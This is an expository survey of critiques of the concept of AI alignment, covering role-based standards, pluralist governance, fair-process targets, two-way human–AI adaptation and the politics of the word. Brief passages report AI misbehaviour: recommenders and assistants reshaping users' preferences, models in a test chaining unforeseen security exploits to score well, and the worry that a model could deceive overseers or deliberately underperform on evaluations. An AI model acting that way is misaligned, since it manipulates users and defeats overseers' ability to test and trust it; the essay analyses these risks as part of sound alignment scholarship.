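Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed that AI systems should instead meet the standards appropriate to their roles. They think existing training already works this way, whatever its designers call it. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT judged whether the answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, not whether they would enjoy them as users. Training therefore targeted a standard, and the rankings were evidence about it. The distinction matters when what users enjoy conflicts with the standard.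 Most users might say that they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted short stories, but their enjoyment doesn't make it acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the copyright holders a veto.

For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. It would not presume to know what its user wants. It would help Maria understand her options without deciding for her which job was better. It would let her values develop without manipulating them, and it might refuse to harm other people on her behalf. Everyone with a stake in an AI system would negotiate its standards, and these would differ by role. Self-driving cars, for example, follow the rules of the road.

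This approach requires less agreement, since people don't have to rank every possible outcome. But each role still has a standard, which is the target for any system in that role, much as each car has its own wheel specification. The general-purpose assistant is the hardest case because its role covers nearly everything. Parents, for example, may disagree sharply about how a good assistant should answer a teenager who has religious doubts.

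When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say each group can run its own AI system if it has little effect on outsiders. For systems with large effects, they hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. They also suggest using norms that people would agree to if they bargained, even if they never have, but then somebody has to work out what those people would accept. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) gives an AI the same kind of task on a much larger scale, so the role-based approach reduces the need for such guesses but doesn't remove it.

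### Living together without agreement

The most direct attack on the word came from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They identified an assumption behind much of the field, which they called the axiom of rational convergence. It holds that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics if they had enough time and information and were free from bias and coercion. They compared it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They thought researchers could likewise drop the axiom of rational convergence and still have a workable approach to AI safety.

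They objected that the question "How do we align AI with human values?" assumes one coherent set of values that somebody can discover and encode. They would ask instead, "How can we live together?" People have long disagreed about whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank, and more education and discussion have not ended such disputes. In this view, societies are held together by practical tools such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together if they all follow the legislature's rules, whatever they think of each other's values.

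On this view an AI system fails when it behaves inappropriately for its setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant for comedy writers and unacceptable from one that gives technical support. Leibo and colleagues proposed four design principles:

- **Contextual grounding:** the system has information about its surroundings, including people's roles and local customs.
- **Community customization:** communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
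- **Continual adaptation:** the system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- **Polycentric governance:** users, app developers, platforms and regulators each have authority over part of its behaviour.

They acknowledged that the first of these has a drawback, because a system needs a great deal of private information to know where its users are and whom they are with.

Leibo and colleagues' charge against the question is too broad. Russell asks how to align machines with human preferences, but he would have a machine learn a separate model for each person. Gabriel assumes that people will go on disagreeing. The charge fits CEV, their main example, better, but Yudkowsky's 2004 essay already contains a reply. CEV requires agreement before acting, and people's extrapolated wishes can also replace the procedure itself.

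Leibo and colleagues concede that careful versions of CEV account for uncertainty by making the AI cautious. They still object that CEV gives an idealised, imaginary humanity authority over the actual one, and that it treats present disagreements as errors to filter out. The first objection is accurate, but the second is only partly so, because the AI would have no mandate on questions where disagreement survived the extrapolation. If disagreement is as durable as Leibo and colleagues believe, CEV would do little except prevent disasters that nearly everyone opposes. How much people would agree after long reflection is an empirical question that nobody knows how to test.

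The proposal by Leibo and colleagues also needs some common standards. It allows for one company to supply a base model with safety limits that communities then build on, and somebody has to choose those limits. Peaceful coexistence is also a goal, and a group bent on conquest does not share it. Leibo and colleagues accept that "anything goes" would be unworkable. They describe the condemnation of war crimes as a principle that people constructed and defend for practical reasons, and that need not be a timeless truth. They give up the search for universal values but keep a few shared rules that make it possible to live without such values.

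Leibo and colleagues want to spread power so widely that no person, company or AI can dominate the rest, and they put less hope in perfecting the aims of any one system. This is sensible if institutions remain strong enough to restrain each system. The proposal is weakest against the danger that worried MIRI, a single system able to overpower all those institutions, because that system's aims would matter a great deal.

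### Which problem is about the target?

By November 2026 critics were combining these arguments. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argued that human values do not define a unique, static target for alignment. Großmann distinguished the normative problem of deciding what the target should be, the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what an action will lead to, and the dynamic problem that the target changes.

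His example of the normative problem comes from work on removing bias from language software. Researchers deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", because they judged the first to be a harmful stereotype and the second to be part of the word's meaning. Even a target as narrow as "unbiased" therefore required a decision about values that could not be settled by measurement.

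To illustrate the epistemic problem, Großmann imagines a drug company that asks an AI to improve how a protein binds to another molecule. The work looks harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on almost the same binding, so the method could now help someone do harm. People lacked a fact that may not have existed when they asked for help, but nobody's values changed.

The dynamic problem includes ordinary changes in social norms, such as attitudes to sexuality or acceptable speech. Großmann was more concerned about changes that AI itself causes, which he called performative target shift. If years of contact with AI systems make people more willing to let them act independently, people will judge the systems by a standard the systems helped to relax.

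Only the normative problem counts directly against a single target. Being unable to identify the target is no evidence that there are several or none, just as a doctor who cannot tell which disease a patient has doesn't conclude that the patient has no particular disease. A target that changes may also be single at any given moment, and the robot that allowed for its owner's changing taste could follow such a target. Performative target shift is more serious, because a system may then do better by changing its judges, as Bob's recommender did. That is a reason to stop the system from changing the target, but it doesn't show that there was no target.

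Großmann also argued that people should fix a target before they judge a system by it. Suppose an AI had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and the design had later contributed to severe harm. Anyone who judged by results alone would have to say that an apparently aligned act had been misaligned. He compared fixing the target first with negligence law, where courts consider what a person could have known at the time. If people work out what they intended only after something goes wrong, they can call any harm "unintended", and "misaligned" then means only that the result was bad.

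That is a good argument for stating targets clearly, and Großmann grants that people can do so for narrow tasks. OpenAI's Model Spec is a written standard that sets a broad target. Großmann's conclusion that alignment "is not well-defined" therefore applies best to alignment with human values in general.

### Shared values and the minimal target

Some defenders reply that people's values have a common core. Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, proposed five values they believe every human group needs: survival, existence that can continue across generations, society, education and truth. A group must keep its members alive, raise children, cooperate, teach the young what they need to know, and be right about the world often enough to do all this. They found support for the five values in Aristotle, Confucius and Thomas Aquinas, and sorted the United Nations'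 17 development goals under them. None of the goals is explicitly about truth, but Hou and Green argued that all of them depend on it.

Their central argument is a reduction to absurdity. If people chose the opposite of any one of the five, humanity would die out and nobody would be left to value anything. Valuing extinction would therefore mean valuing the end of valuing, which they call absurd.

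This doesn't quite follow. People often value things that will happen after they die, as when someone writes a will. A person who wanted humanity to end would hold a terrible view but not a contradictory one. The argument does show that any group that lasts must act on these five values to some extent, which is probably enough for Hou and Green's practical purpose.

The five values leave most questions open, which is a larger difficulty. A cruel and very unequal society could survive for centuries, educate its children and know a good deal about the world. The values may also compete. Continuing across generations raises the question of how many people there should be and how well they should live, and Arrhenius's theorems apply to that question. Hou and Green describe the five as the most abstract level of guidance and say developers must turn them into more specific principles before training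 a model on them. People with different values would probably write different principles.

A more modest defence is that the only target alignment needs is avoiding catastrophe. Yudkowsky relied on something like this in 2001, when he argued that a target exists because people broadly agree about extinction. Gabriel calls such views minimalist. They require AI to fit some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, but not to find the best scheme.

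Leibo and colleagues answered that "prevent human extinction" seems universal only when it is vague. Anyone who turns it into a plan has to decide what sacrifices are acceptable in the meantime, who should make them and which parts of human life must be preserved. They also cite evidence that many cultures put sacred values above survival. Großmann answered that people cannot list the catastrophic risks in advance, because small changes in a complex society may combine and cross thresholds that nobody foresaw.

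These replies show that preventing catastrophe is hard and controversial, but not that the target is unclear. Two governments can agree that extinction would be a failure and still disagree about who should pay to prevent it. Failing to foresee a disaster is an epistemic problem in Großmann's own sense. The objection is therefore weaker against the minimal target than against any richer one.

The minimal target of avoiding disaster is still incomplete, because a system also needs some other task. It would be dangerous as a system's only goal, since an AI that tried to minimize the chance of extinction might forbid all risky research and keep everyone under constant watch. It works better as a limit on a system that has another task. People then have to decide how much risk to accept, and they won't all choose the same level.

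### Is a fair process a fixed target?

*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) gave the fullest reply to the problem of disagreement. It criticises two common targets, human intentions and the "helpful, honest and harmless" standard. It argues that neither gives enough guidance to a system that deals with several parties in many different settings, and that neither has the right kind of justification, which is a public one that the people who live with the system could accept despite their different beliefs. It holds that the right target is whatever principles come out of fair processes.

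The principles need not be the same everywhere. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which takes a similar view, allows them to vary to some extent with the practice in question and with local customs. They can also change when people deliberate again. This account therefore drops the assumptions that there is only one target and that it stays fixed.

Großmann considered this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but replied that it only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. Fairness does need defining, and *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on this approach, starts from the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose two people want the last place on a course, and one's claim is twice as strong as the other's. Giving the place to the stronger claimant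 leaves the other with nothing, and tossing a coin ignores the difference in their claims. A lottery with odds of two to one respects both claims in proportion, but many people would find it strange to leave the decision to chance when they know whose claim is stronger.

Gabriel's three ways of finding principles may also lead to different results. For example, they may differ on whether a public AI tutor that can serve only some of a country's pupils should serve the poorest first. Human rights that only forbid harm do not settle the question. People behind a veil of ignorance would probably say yes, because they might turn out to be poor. Voters who know they are comfortably off might say no. People would need another fair method to choose fairly among these three, and then another to choose that one. Gabriel saw "the prospect of regress" in the question of how people should vote on principles.

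Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a parliamentary approach. In the usual version, rival moral theories send delegates to an imaginary parliament, and theories that seem more likely to be true get more seats. Gabriel had objected that people who used this method would still have to persuade others that their allocation of seats was right. Eckersley had objected that any such scheme needs an exchange rate between theories and does not escape the impossibility results.

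Countries face the same regress when they adopt constitutions, and they end it when enough people accept a first procedure that includes a way to amend itself. Yudkowsky's "initial dynamic" was meant to work like this too. The starting point still favours some people. Gabriel starts from the idea that people are free and equal, and the essayist Daniel Bashir points out that these are the categories of liberal democracy, which feel natural in some societies and not in others. Someone who believes that religious authorities should decide moral questions will not see giving each person one vote as neutral.

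A fair process is therefore a fixed target only in a limited sense. It fixes a standard of fairness and the rule that a system should follow whatever principles are currently in force, but not the principles themselves. People can even revise the standard, as long as they use a procedure they already accept. The principles do not exist until people have deliberated, just as a court's ruling does not exist until the court has heard the case.

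Moving the problem in this way may still be progress, because more people can usually agree on a procedure than on values. People who will never agree about abortion often accept the same election rules, and Leibo and colleagues' legislature works for the same reason. Agreement on a procedure doesn't help with people who reject the procedure.

The process must be independent of the AI systems it governs. If a government asks an AI to summarise public comments, draft the options and answer voters' questions about them, the AI could steer people towards principles it already satisfies. It would then count as aligned without having changed. A fair process therefore needs rules about what AI systems may do within it, and people must be able to settle those rules without depending on the systems' advice.

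## The objection that adjustment should run both ways, 2024 to 2026

Most critics who doubted that there is a single target still expected only the AI system to adjust. Gabriel's fair process, for example, lets people revise their principles, but the system then has to follow them. Since 2024, researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have argued that people and AI systems should adjust to each other. This is close to the mutual sense that Stokes and Hewitt gave "aligning" in 1976.

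### Bidirectional alignment

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, objected that researchers usually treat alignment as a static, one-way process of fitting AI to people. They based their alternative on a literature review, starting with 34,213 papers, mostly from conferences on human-computer interaction, language technology and machine learning between January 2019 and January 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "human" and "alignment", which left 2,136 papers, and kept 411 that could help answer six questions, such as which human values researchers had built into AI models and how designers could help people and AI work together. Thirteen researchers labelled the papers, with two reading each one.

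In their scheme, "aligning AI to humans" covers the familiar work of finding out what people value, from ratings, conversations or the options they discard, and then training, customising and testing systems accordingly. "Aligning humans to AI" covers helping people understand a system, notice its mistakes and decide how far to trust it. It also includes teaching people to work with AI or learn from it, as when a tutoring program teaches coding or public speaking, and studying how AI affects jobs, relationships and social norms.

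Suppose a doctor's X-ray program often misses fractures in children, so she learns to check those images herself. In this scheme she has aligned herself to the AI, although the program is at fault and her goal of a correct diagnosis hasn't changed.

Shen and colleagues found neglected topics in both directions. Researchers who fitted AI to people relied heavily on explicit feedback such as ratings, and tested systems with automatic benchmarks much more often than with people. None of the papers examined loyalty or protecting the environment, two of the 69 values on the review's list. Researchers who studied how people adapt often tried to explain a system's individual decisions, but seldom taught people general skills for using and criticising AI. Most assumed the AI would be less capable than the person. The effects on society remained largely unexplored, though this gap may partly reflect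 where Shen and colleagues looked, since sociologists and psychologists mostly publish outside computing conferences.

The idea soon had a following. A 2025 workshop at a machine learning conference drew more than 100 submissions, and a session at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, filled its room. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) reported both in a plan for another CHI workshop in April 2026. The organisers included researchers from OpenAI and Google. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement of the argument, changed "aligning humans to AI" to "aligning humans with AI", which sounds less as if the machine were the standard.

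### A process that does not finish

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed a narrower literature. They screened 734 computer science papers published up to November 2023, followed up references, and ended with 172 papers on value alignment. One researcher labelled the abstract, introduction and conclusion of every paper, and the full text of 85. The review team concluded that value alignment is "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents", in which both express abstract values and put them into practice in different settings.

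The process has to continue because the relevant values change, at very different speeds. A care robot may need new priorities as soon as it moves from a patient's room to a relative's. A social media user who once wanted entertainment may later want to scroll less, so the recommender system has to learn the new preference. Over generations, a society may stop accepting a duel as the proper answer to an insult, and people may then have to replace systems built on the old values.

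In these examples, people or their circumstances change first and the system then adjusts, so a process can continue indefinitely and still run in one direction. McKinlay and colleagues also discuss how systems influence people, but mainly as a danger. They cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry about "moral deskilling", that long contact with autonomous machines could weaken people's moral abilities.

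Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked users what part they would like to play in alignment. They recruited 12 people from different academic disciplines through their own networks and studied how the participants used language models as research assistants. Two weeks before the workshops, participants received a diary form for recording moments when a model's answer did not fit the situation. They then met in small groups for four workshops of about three hours each, three of them online. Each group discussed which values had been at stake, chose one kind of misalignment and described what its members wanted instead. Participants also used images supplied by the researchers to build metaphors for what they would do, and sketched controls for a better interface.

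One participant, whose group worked with vulnerable people, had asked ChatGPT for advice on handling distress during a study. The reply suggested that excluding people in the middle of a mental health crisis would make the research less faithful to lived experience. The participant compared using a language model to herding goats, which are less obedient than sheep. In their view, a few rogue answers can ruin a large piece of work. Light guidance is sometimes enough, they thought, but sometimes an expert has to step in. They would have liked to know in advance how unruly the model was, which situations made it worse and how much skill it took to manage. They also sketched an interface that disclosed the assumptions behind the model's answers.

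A goat herder adapts a lot to the goats, but the goats don't decide where the herd should end up. Most of the other proposals were similar. One participant wanted a world map showing which regions an answer drew on, another wanted sliders for trading one value against another, and a third wanted a daily limit on use. Several participants saw not using the model at all as a way to protect what they valued.

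Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that many participants expected the system to do the changing and found it hard to imagine a reciprocal role for themselves. The participants had three hours to imagine shaping alignment together with a machine, and they mostly came up with better ways to steer it. The study included twelve people from the researchers' own networks, so it cannot show what users in general want, and nobody built or tested the interfaces.

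### Adapting, learning and changing one's values

Arguments for two-way alignment often fail to distinguish three claims: that people do adapt to AI, that they should learn to use it well, and that their values may legitimately change because of it.

There is good evidence that people adapt to the technology they use, though it doesn't show that they should. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which writing with an AI assistant changed how people wrote and how they saw their writing. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users, in which altering what appeared in people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

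Learning to use AI well is compatible with a one-way standard. The doctor changes her habits and her beliefs about the X-ray program but still judges it by the same standard. But skilled users may end up doing the developer's work. If doctors reliably catch the fractures the program misses, the company has less reason to fix it. Arzberger and colleagues therefore want participation to be optional, with designers and developers still responsible for harm. One of their participants had no interest in learning tricks for writing better prompts.

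Suppose a man asks a chatbot how farms raise chickens, thinks about the answers for a few weeks and stops eating meat. If the answers were accurate and he could check them, few people would call this manipulation, since a book could have had the same effect. But cases like his conflict with the assumption that only the system adjusts, because the system helped change the values it is supposed to match.

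The 2024 definition of aligning humans to AI mentions only cognitive and behavioural adaptation, most of which need not change people's values. But elsewhere in the review, Shen and colleagues expect human values to evolve alongside AI, and they suggest forecasting those changes and preparing AI systems to fit them. Such a forecast may be self-fulfilling. If developers expect people to care less about privacy, and therefore let an assistant share more of its users' information, users may get used to the sharing and care less.

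### Agreement reached by changing people

The main reply to two-way alignment is that it lets a system succeed by changing its users. On a privacy scale where 0 means an assistant never shares personal information and 10 means it shares everything, a user might want 2 while the assistant behaves at 8. The developer could move the assistant to 2, the two sides could meet at 5, or the user could get used to the assistant and come to accept 8. All three outcomes close the gap, so they score the same on a measure of agreement alone. Only the first gets full marks against a standard fixed at what the user originally wanted.

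Changing the user may also be the cheapest option, because a company has to pay to retrain a model but not for people to get used to it. Complaints about privacy would fall as users gave up objecting, and a company that tracked only complaints would conclude that it had solved the problem.

The two sides also have unequal power, because a company can influence millions of people by changing one model, while each of them has very little influence over it. McKinlay and colleagues point out that an autonomous system almost certainly acts on behalf of some other person or group. They argue that we therefore shouldn't assume the system should always give way, since the interests behind it may be legitimate. But this also means that a user who moves towards the assistant may be moving towards whatever suits its owner. Splitting the difference may be fair between neighbours who disagree about a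 fence, but a company that can choose its assistant's starting position gains by making it more extreme.

A one-way standard doesn't automatically protect people, however. Kanwal and Tran complain that if we check only whether people's expressed preferences are satisfied, we can't tell whether a system respected them or won compliance "by shaping what humans come to want". Bob's recommender satisfied him by shaping what he wanted. A rule that the assistant gets no credit for changes it has caused protects the user who wants 2. She can still change her mind after talking to a friend, and the assistant should then follow her.

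If developers also make the system ignore every change it has caused, the rule becomes too strict, because the chatbot would keep suggesting chicken recipes to the man who has given up meat. They can avoid this by separating what the system should do now from how well it did earlier. The chatbot can suggest vegetarian recipes, while its developers judge the earlier conversations by whether its answers were accurate and fair, without counting the man's new opinion as a success or a failure. But they would then need a standard for fair influence, even though they started from a one-way account.

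### Telling influence from manipulation

People who want to allow influence but prevent manipulation need at least four things:

- a comparison with what the person would have come to want without the system
- limits on the means, such as a ban on deception and pressure
- a real chance for the person to refuse or to change back
- a judge other than the system, its owner or the changed person alone, since Bob the conspiracy theorist approves of what happened to him

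Existing proposals supply some of these. *Co-Alignment* (2025) describes a scheme in which a human and an AI adapt to each other during a shared task, with a "KL budget" that limits how far each may shift. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In tests, communication methods that the two developed themselves worked 84% better than hand-designed ones, and performance in unfamiliar conditions became 23% more robust. But the tests used simulated stand-ins for people, so they show little about how such a system would affect anyone's values.

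A limit on the size of a change also ignores how the change came about. Suppose a patient thinks there is an 80% chance that a drug works, and an AI talks her down to 20%. The divergence of her new belief from her old one is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 0.83

This is the same whether the AI showed her real trial results or invented them. A budget of 0.5 would block both the honest correction and the lie, and a budget of 1 would allow both. *Co-Alignment* leaves open what limits on AI influence would be appropriate.

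Kanwal and Tran come closer, because they limit both how much a system may change a person's preferences and how it may do so. They would compare how the preferences develop when the person uses the system with how they develop under a baseline, such as very little intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They would then limit both the total difference and the speed of change. Their limit on distorting beliefs rules out the invented trial results. They would also have the system keep a person's options open when it is unsure what the person wants.

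Some manipulation could still get through. A companion chatbot might turn cold whenever its user mentions seeing friends. This would involve no lies, and if it worked slowly enough, it might stay within the limits on size and speed. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline or the size of any limit, and they concede that a baseline of no intervention suits cases of manipulation better than cases where someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

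Shen and colleagues propose a different kind of protection, which they call "safeguarding co-adaptation". People would be able to halt or redirect an AI system, practise supervising it in simulations, and monitor it on dashboards that flag unusual behaviour. They would also have tools for checking whether the system's account of itself matches its internal activity. These measures would help against a system that lies or seeks power, but they include no test of whether a change in someone's values was legitimate. An assistant that always shares a little too much would not set off an alarm for departures from its normal behaviour. Training in critical thinking would help somewhat more, but people whose standards have already shifted will judge the system by their new standards. In their plan for the 2026 workshop, Shen and colleagues still listed as questions for discussion which values should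 guide mutual adjustment and how to measure it.

Arzberger and colleagues describe the chance to refuse most clearly. They want users to be able to push back against a system or stop using it, which protects people who notice what is happening to them. Neither the 2024 review nor Kanwal and Tran settle who should judge the cases that users don't notice.

Consent in advance makes some of these cases easier. Someone who asks an AI tutor to help her enjoy opera has chosen the change herself, and an outsider can later check whether the tutor did what she asked. Advance consent is much less useful for an assistant that people consult about everything, because nobody can list beforehand all the ways years of conversation might change them.

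## The objection that the word hides ethical and political choices, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018 critics have complained that the word "alignment" makes moral questions look technical. These questions include how far an assistant may change its users and whose wishes it should follow. Mechanics also use the word for wheels and lenses, and they can leave the specification to the manufacturer. AI researchers who think of their work in the same way may leave the choice of target to somebody else, or make it themselves without noticing.

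### From what people do to what they ought to do

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most research on "value alignment" was about the "A" and neglected the "V". They thought this led researchers into the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of drawing a moral conclusion from facts alone. If few people tell the truth, it doesn't follow that lying is ethical. A machine that learns how to behave by watching people likewise infers what it should do from what they do.

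A designer could fill the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues grant that this makes the argument valid, but they reject the premise because most people cheat a little, and people don't want even other humans to have all the values they see around them.

They distinguish two kinds of value alignment. In mimetic alignment, a machine imitates people, so it is as honest as the average person. In anchored alignment, its designers tie its behaviour to something valuable in itself, so it is always honest, apart from familiar exceptions such as lying to a gunman who asks where your spouse is.

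Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay imitated the people it talked to, and judged only by how closely it did so, it was a success. People sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in the same way, and Microsoft shut it down.

A robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians behaved better, because the pedestrians it watched kept politely to the right. Kim and colleagues suggest that it would have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street. Its designers therefore made an ethical choice when they decided which pedestrians it would watch, although this looks like an ordinary decision about data.

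Their best example is the Moral Machine, a website that collected more than 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should save. One team used the answers to build a decision rule that adds up people's preferences by Borda count. The rule assumes that the option with the most points is the right thing to do. This assumption is easy to miss inside a voting formula, and Kim and colleagues doubt it. They point out that Pennsylvania's legislators voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote.

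One anchor they propose is a test of consistency. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would install security and nobody could get away with it, so the theft fails the test. A machine could apply the test by logic and learn the facts about shops from observation.

Kim and colleagues show that a moral premise is needed, and somebody has to choose it. They don't show that the word "alignment" caused researchers to overlook that premise.

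### An empty word that raters fill

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, based their account of the word "alignment" on the work of the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier is a term with no fixed meaning, which different groups can support because each gives it a meaning of its own. A campaign for "change" can attract people who want lower taxes and people who want higher pensions, as long as nobody asks what the change would be. Laclau connected such terms with power, since groups compete to have everyone accept their meaning.

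Developers have to give "alignment" a more specific meaning when they train a model. They need data, usually people's judgements of a model's answers, and have to decide what to ask those people. Kirk and colleagues classify these decisions along two dimensions. Developers can ask raters about a broad goal, such as which answer is better, or about named qualities such as safety. They can also either define the terms in detail (the prescriptive approach) or let the raters interpret them (the descriptive approach).

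| | Developer defines the terms | Raters interpret the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broad goal | Raters choose the "best" summary, using guidelines that describe a good one | Visitors to a website vote for the better of two chatbots' answers |
| Named qualities | Raters judge "safety" by objectives drawn from Google's AI Principles | Raters choose the more "harmless" answer by their own idea of harm |

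The details can be surprisingly small. One set of guidelines for judging summaries told raters to prefer the present tense.

The prescriptive approach suits a developer who wants a model to reflect one set of beliefs, and it treats disagreement between raters as an error to reduce. The descriptive approach suits a developer who wants to record a range of beliefs and who may want to study the disagreement itself. Some researchers have mixed the two up. Kirk and colleagues quote a paper on summaries that calls evaluation subjective and, on the same page, treats disagreement as "noise" that averaging might reduce.

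Kirk and colleagues' scheme is more convincing than the label "empty signifier". Critics can use it to ask a developer for specific information, such as the guidelines and how the developer handled disagreement. But "empty" is an exaggeration, since MIRI, Russell and Christiano had each given "alignment" a fairly definite meaning by 2018. The problem is more that the word has several meanings and speakers can move between them.

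### Keeping two meanings available

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) make this second charge in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Many words are polysemous, which means they have several related meanings. LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy strategic when speakers benefit from having more than one meaning available, for example because they can deny having meant the more ambitious one. It is enough that the effect is foreseeable and that institutions reward it, even if no one intends to deceive. They coined "glosslighting" for using a technical term to evoke its everyday meaning while still being able to retreat to the technical one.

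To the public, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI and humanity, but researchers may use it to mean that a model scores well on a measure of what raters prefer. For example, a company might announce that its new assistant is "better aligned", and newspapers might report that it is more ethical. If the assistant then gives someone cruel advice, the company can reply that it meant only that raters preferred the new model's answers.

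LaCroix and colleagues support the charge mainly with examples of how people use AI terms, which cannot show how many listeners are misled. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method made them value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the method.

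LaCroix and colleagues also observe that "misaligned" has replaced "bug", the word programmers used for unintended behaviour when they built AI systems from explicit rules. "Misaligned" makes a similar fault sound like a philosophical disagreement between humans and a machine. LaCroix and colleagues link the new word to a shift from debugging a system before its release to managing its behaviour afterwards.

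The older word, "bug", also makes it clearer who is responsible. A bug is the developer's mistake, and customers expect the developer to fix it. One ChatGPT user lost data to a badly written macro. If an ordinary spreadsheet program had deleted the same data, the user would probably have called it a bug and complained to the manufacturer.

But the word "bug" can hide choices too. If a company builds a recommender system to maximise clicks and the system makes its users miserable, nobody would find a bug in it, because it is doing what its developers intended. A critic can still call it misaligned with its users' interests, so in this case "alignment" makes the moral question easier to raise.

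### Values that researchers leave undefined

In a paper published in August 2026, Smart and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers skip the question of what values are. They started with four widely cited papers on training models from human feedback, including the InstructGPT paper, and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept the 94 that were about value alignment. Two members of the team read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

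Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the 94 papers they examined neither defined nor described values. Many used "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably. Only 29 reported how many people had rated answers, and some replaced human raters with other AI models, a trend Smart and colleagues call "alignment without humans".

Their readers often disagreed about what a paper said, so some of these findings are firmer than others. Kappa measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

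| Finding | Share of papers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 0.54 |
| Uses preferences in place of values | 82% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 0.37 |
| Names no particular group whose values count | 91% | 0.30 |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 0.13 |

The readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. But two people who each answered "no" at random for 79% of the papers would agree about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67), so the headline figure is one of the weaker results.

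Readers agreed more closely on how many papers use preferences in place of values. But that share partly reflects the sample, because papers that cite famous work on learning from preferences are likely to be about preferences. Dönmez and Falenska had searched much more widely and also found that many authors don't make their target clear, which makes the general finding easier to believe.

Smart and colleagues argue that researchers who leave values undefined still commit themselves to a view of values, usually the preferentist one that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticised. Readers of a technical paper may never learn that the researchers have adopted this view.

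### Engineering without machine goals

In *Asymmetric Communication* (July 2026), Fenoglio criticizes "alignment" for almost the opposite reason. Fenoglio accepts engineering language but objects to the idea that a machine has goals to align.

Fenoglio argues that a language model's output counts as right or wrong only because people judge it by the standards of their own practices, and that only people can answer for the consequences. Training on people's ratings restricts what a model produces without giving it the raters' reasons. Alignment, in this account, is therefore "constraint engineering" carried out by human institutions. Failures such as scoring well without doing the task are still real, just as metal fatigue is a real problem that engineers can test for even though aircraft have no desires.

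Fenoglio worries that researchers who look for the right goals inside a machine will neglect the institutions that keep people accountable for it. This objection is political, but its target is the word's suggestion that the machine has a mind. Engineering language can make responsibility clearer. After a bridge collapses, investigators ask who designed it, who inspected it and who allowed traffic on it, rather than what the bridge was trying to do.

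It is hard to predict what a system will do without talking about goals. Fenoglio discusses an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which models taking a test chained together security exploits that nobody had foreseen. Fenoglio says that the system had no goal of its own and "optimized the goal it was given". Even this description uses the word "goal", and it helps engineers who want to prevent another breach because it suggests that the models will try other routes to a high score. People can talk this way without holding the model responsible.

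### Three ideals that can conflict

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *"AI Alignment" Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, ask two questions of anyone who uses the word: what are you aligning, and with what? They presented the paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and found three main sets of answers:

| Ideal | What people want to align | What they want to align it with |
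|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | The measurable behaviour of a system | The developer's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | A system in use, including its social setting | An outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a future, very capable system optimises for | Targets that don't involve taking over |

These differ from the three senses given to the word by 2018 by MIRI, Russell and Christiano, who were all worried about advanced AI. Jha and colleagues also consider people who worry mainly about bias, misinformation and inequality, and engineers who only want a product to work. The recommender system that maximises clicks succeeds in task reliability but fails in social judiciousness.

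In Jha and colleagues' main example, researchers reduce how often a language model makes things up. The model becomes more reliable and spreads less misinformation. Someone worried about AI takeover might still object, because a model with a more accurate picture of its own situation could be better at deceiving its overseers or at deliberately doing badly when they test its abilities. Jha and colleagues haven't measured this effect, and they list it as a question for experiments.

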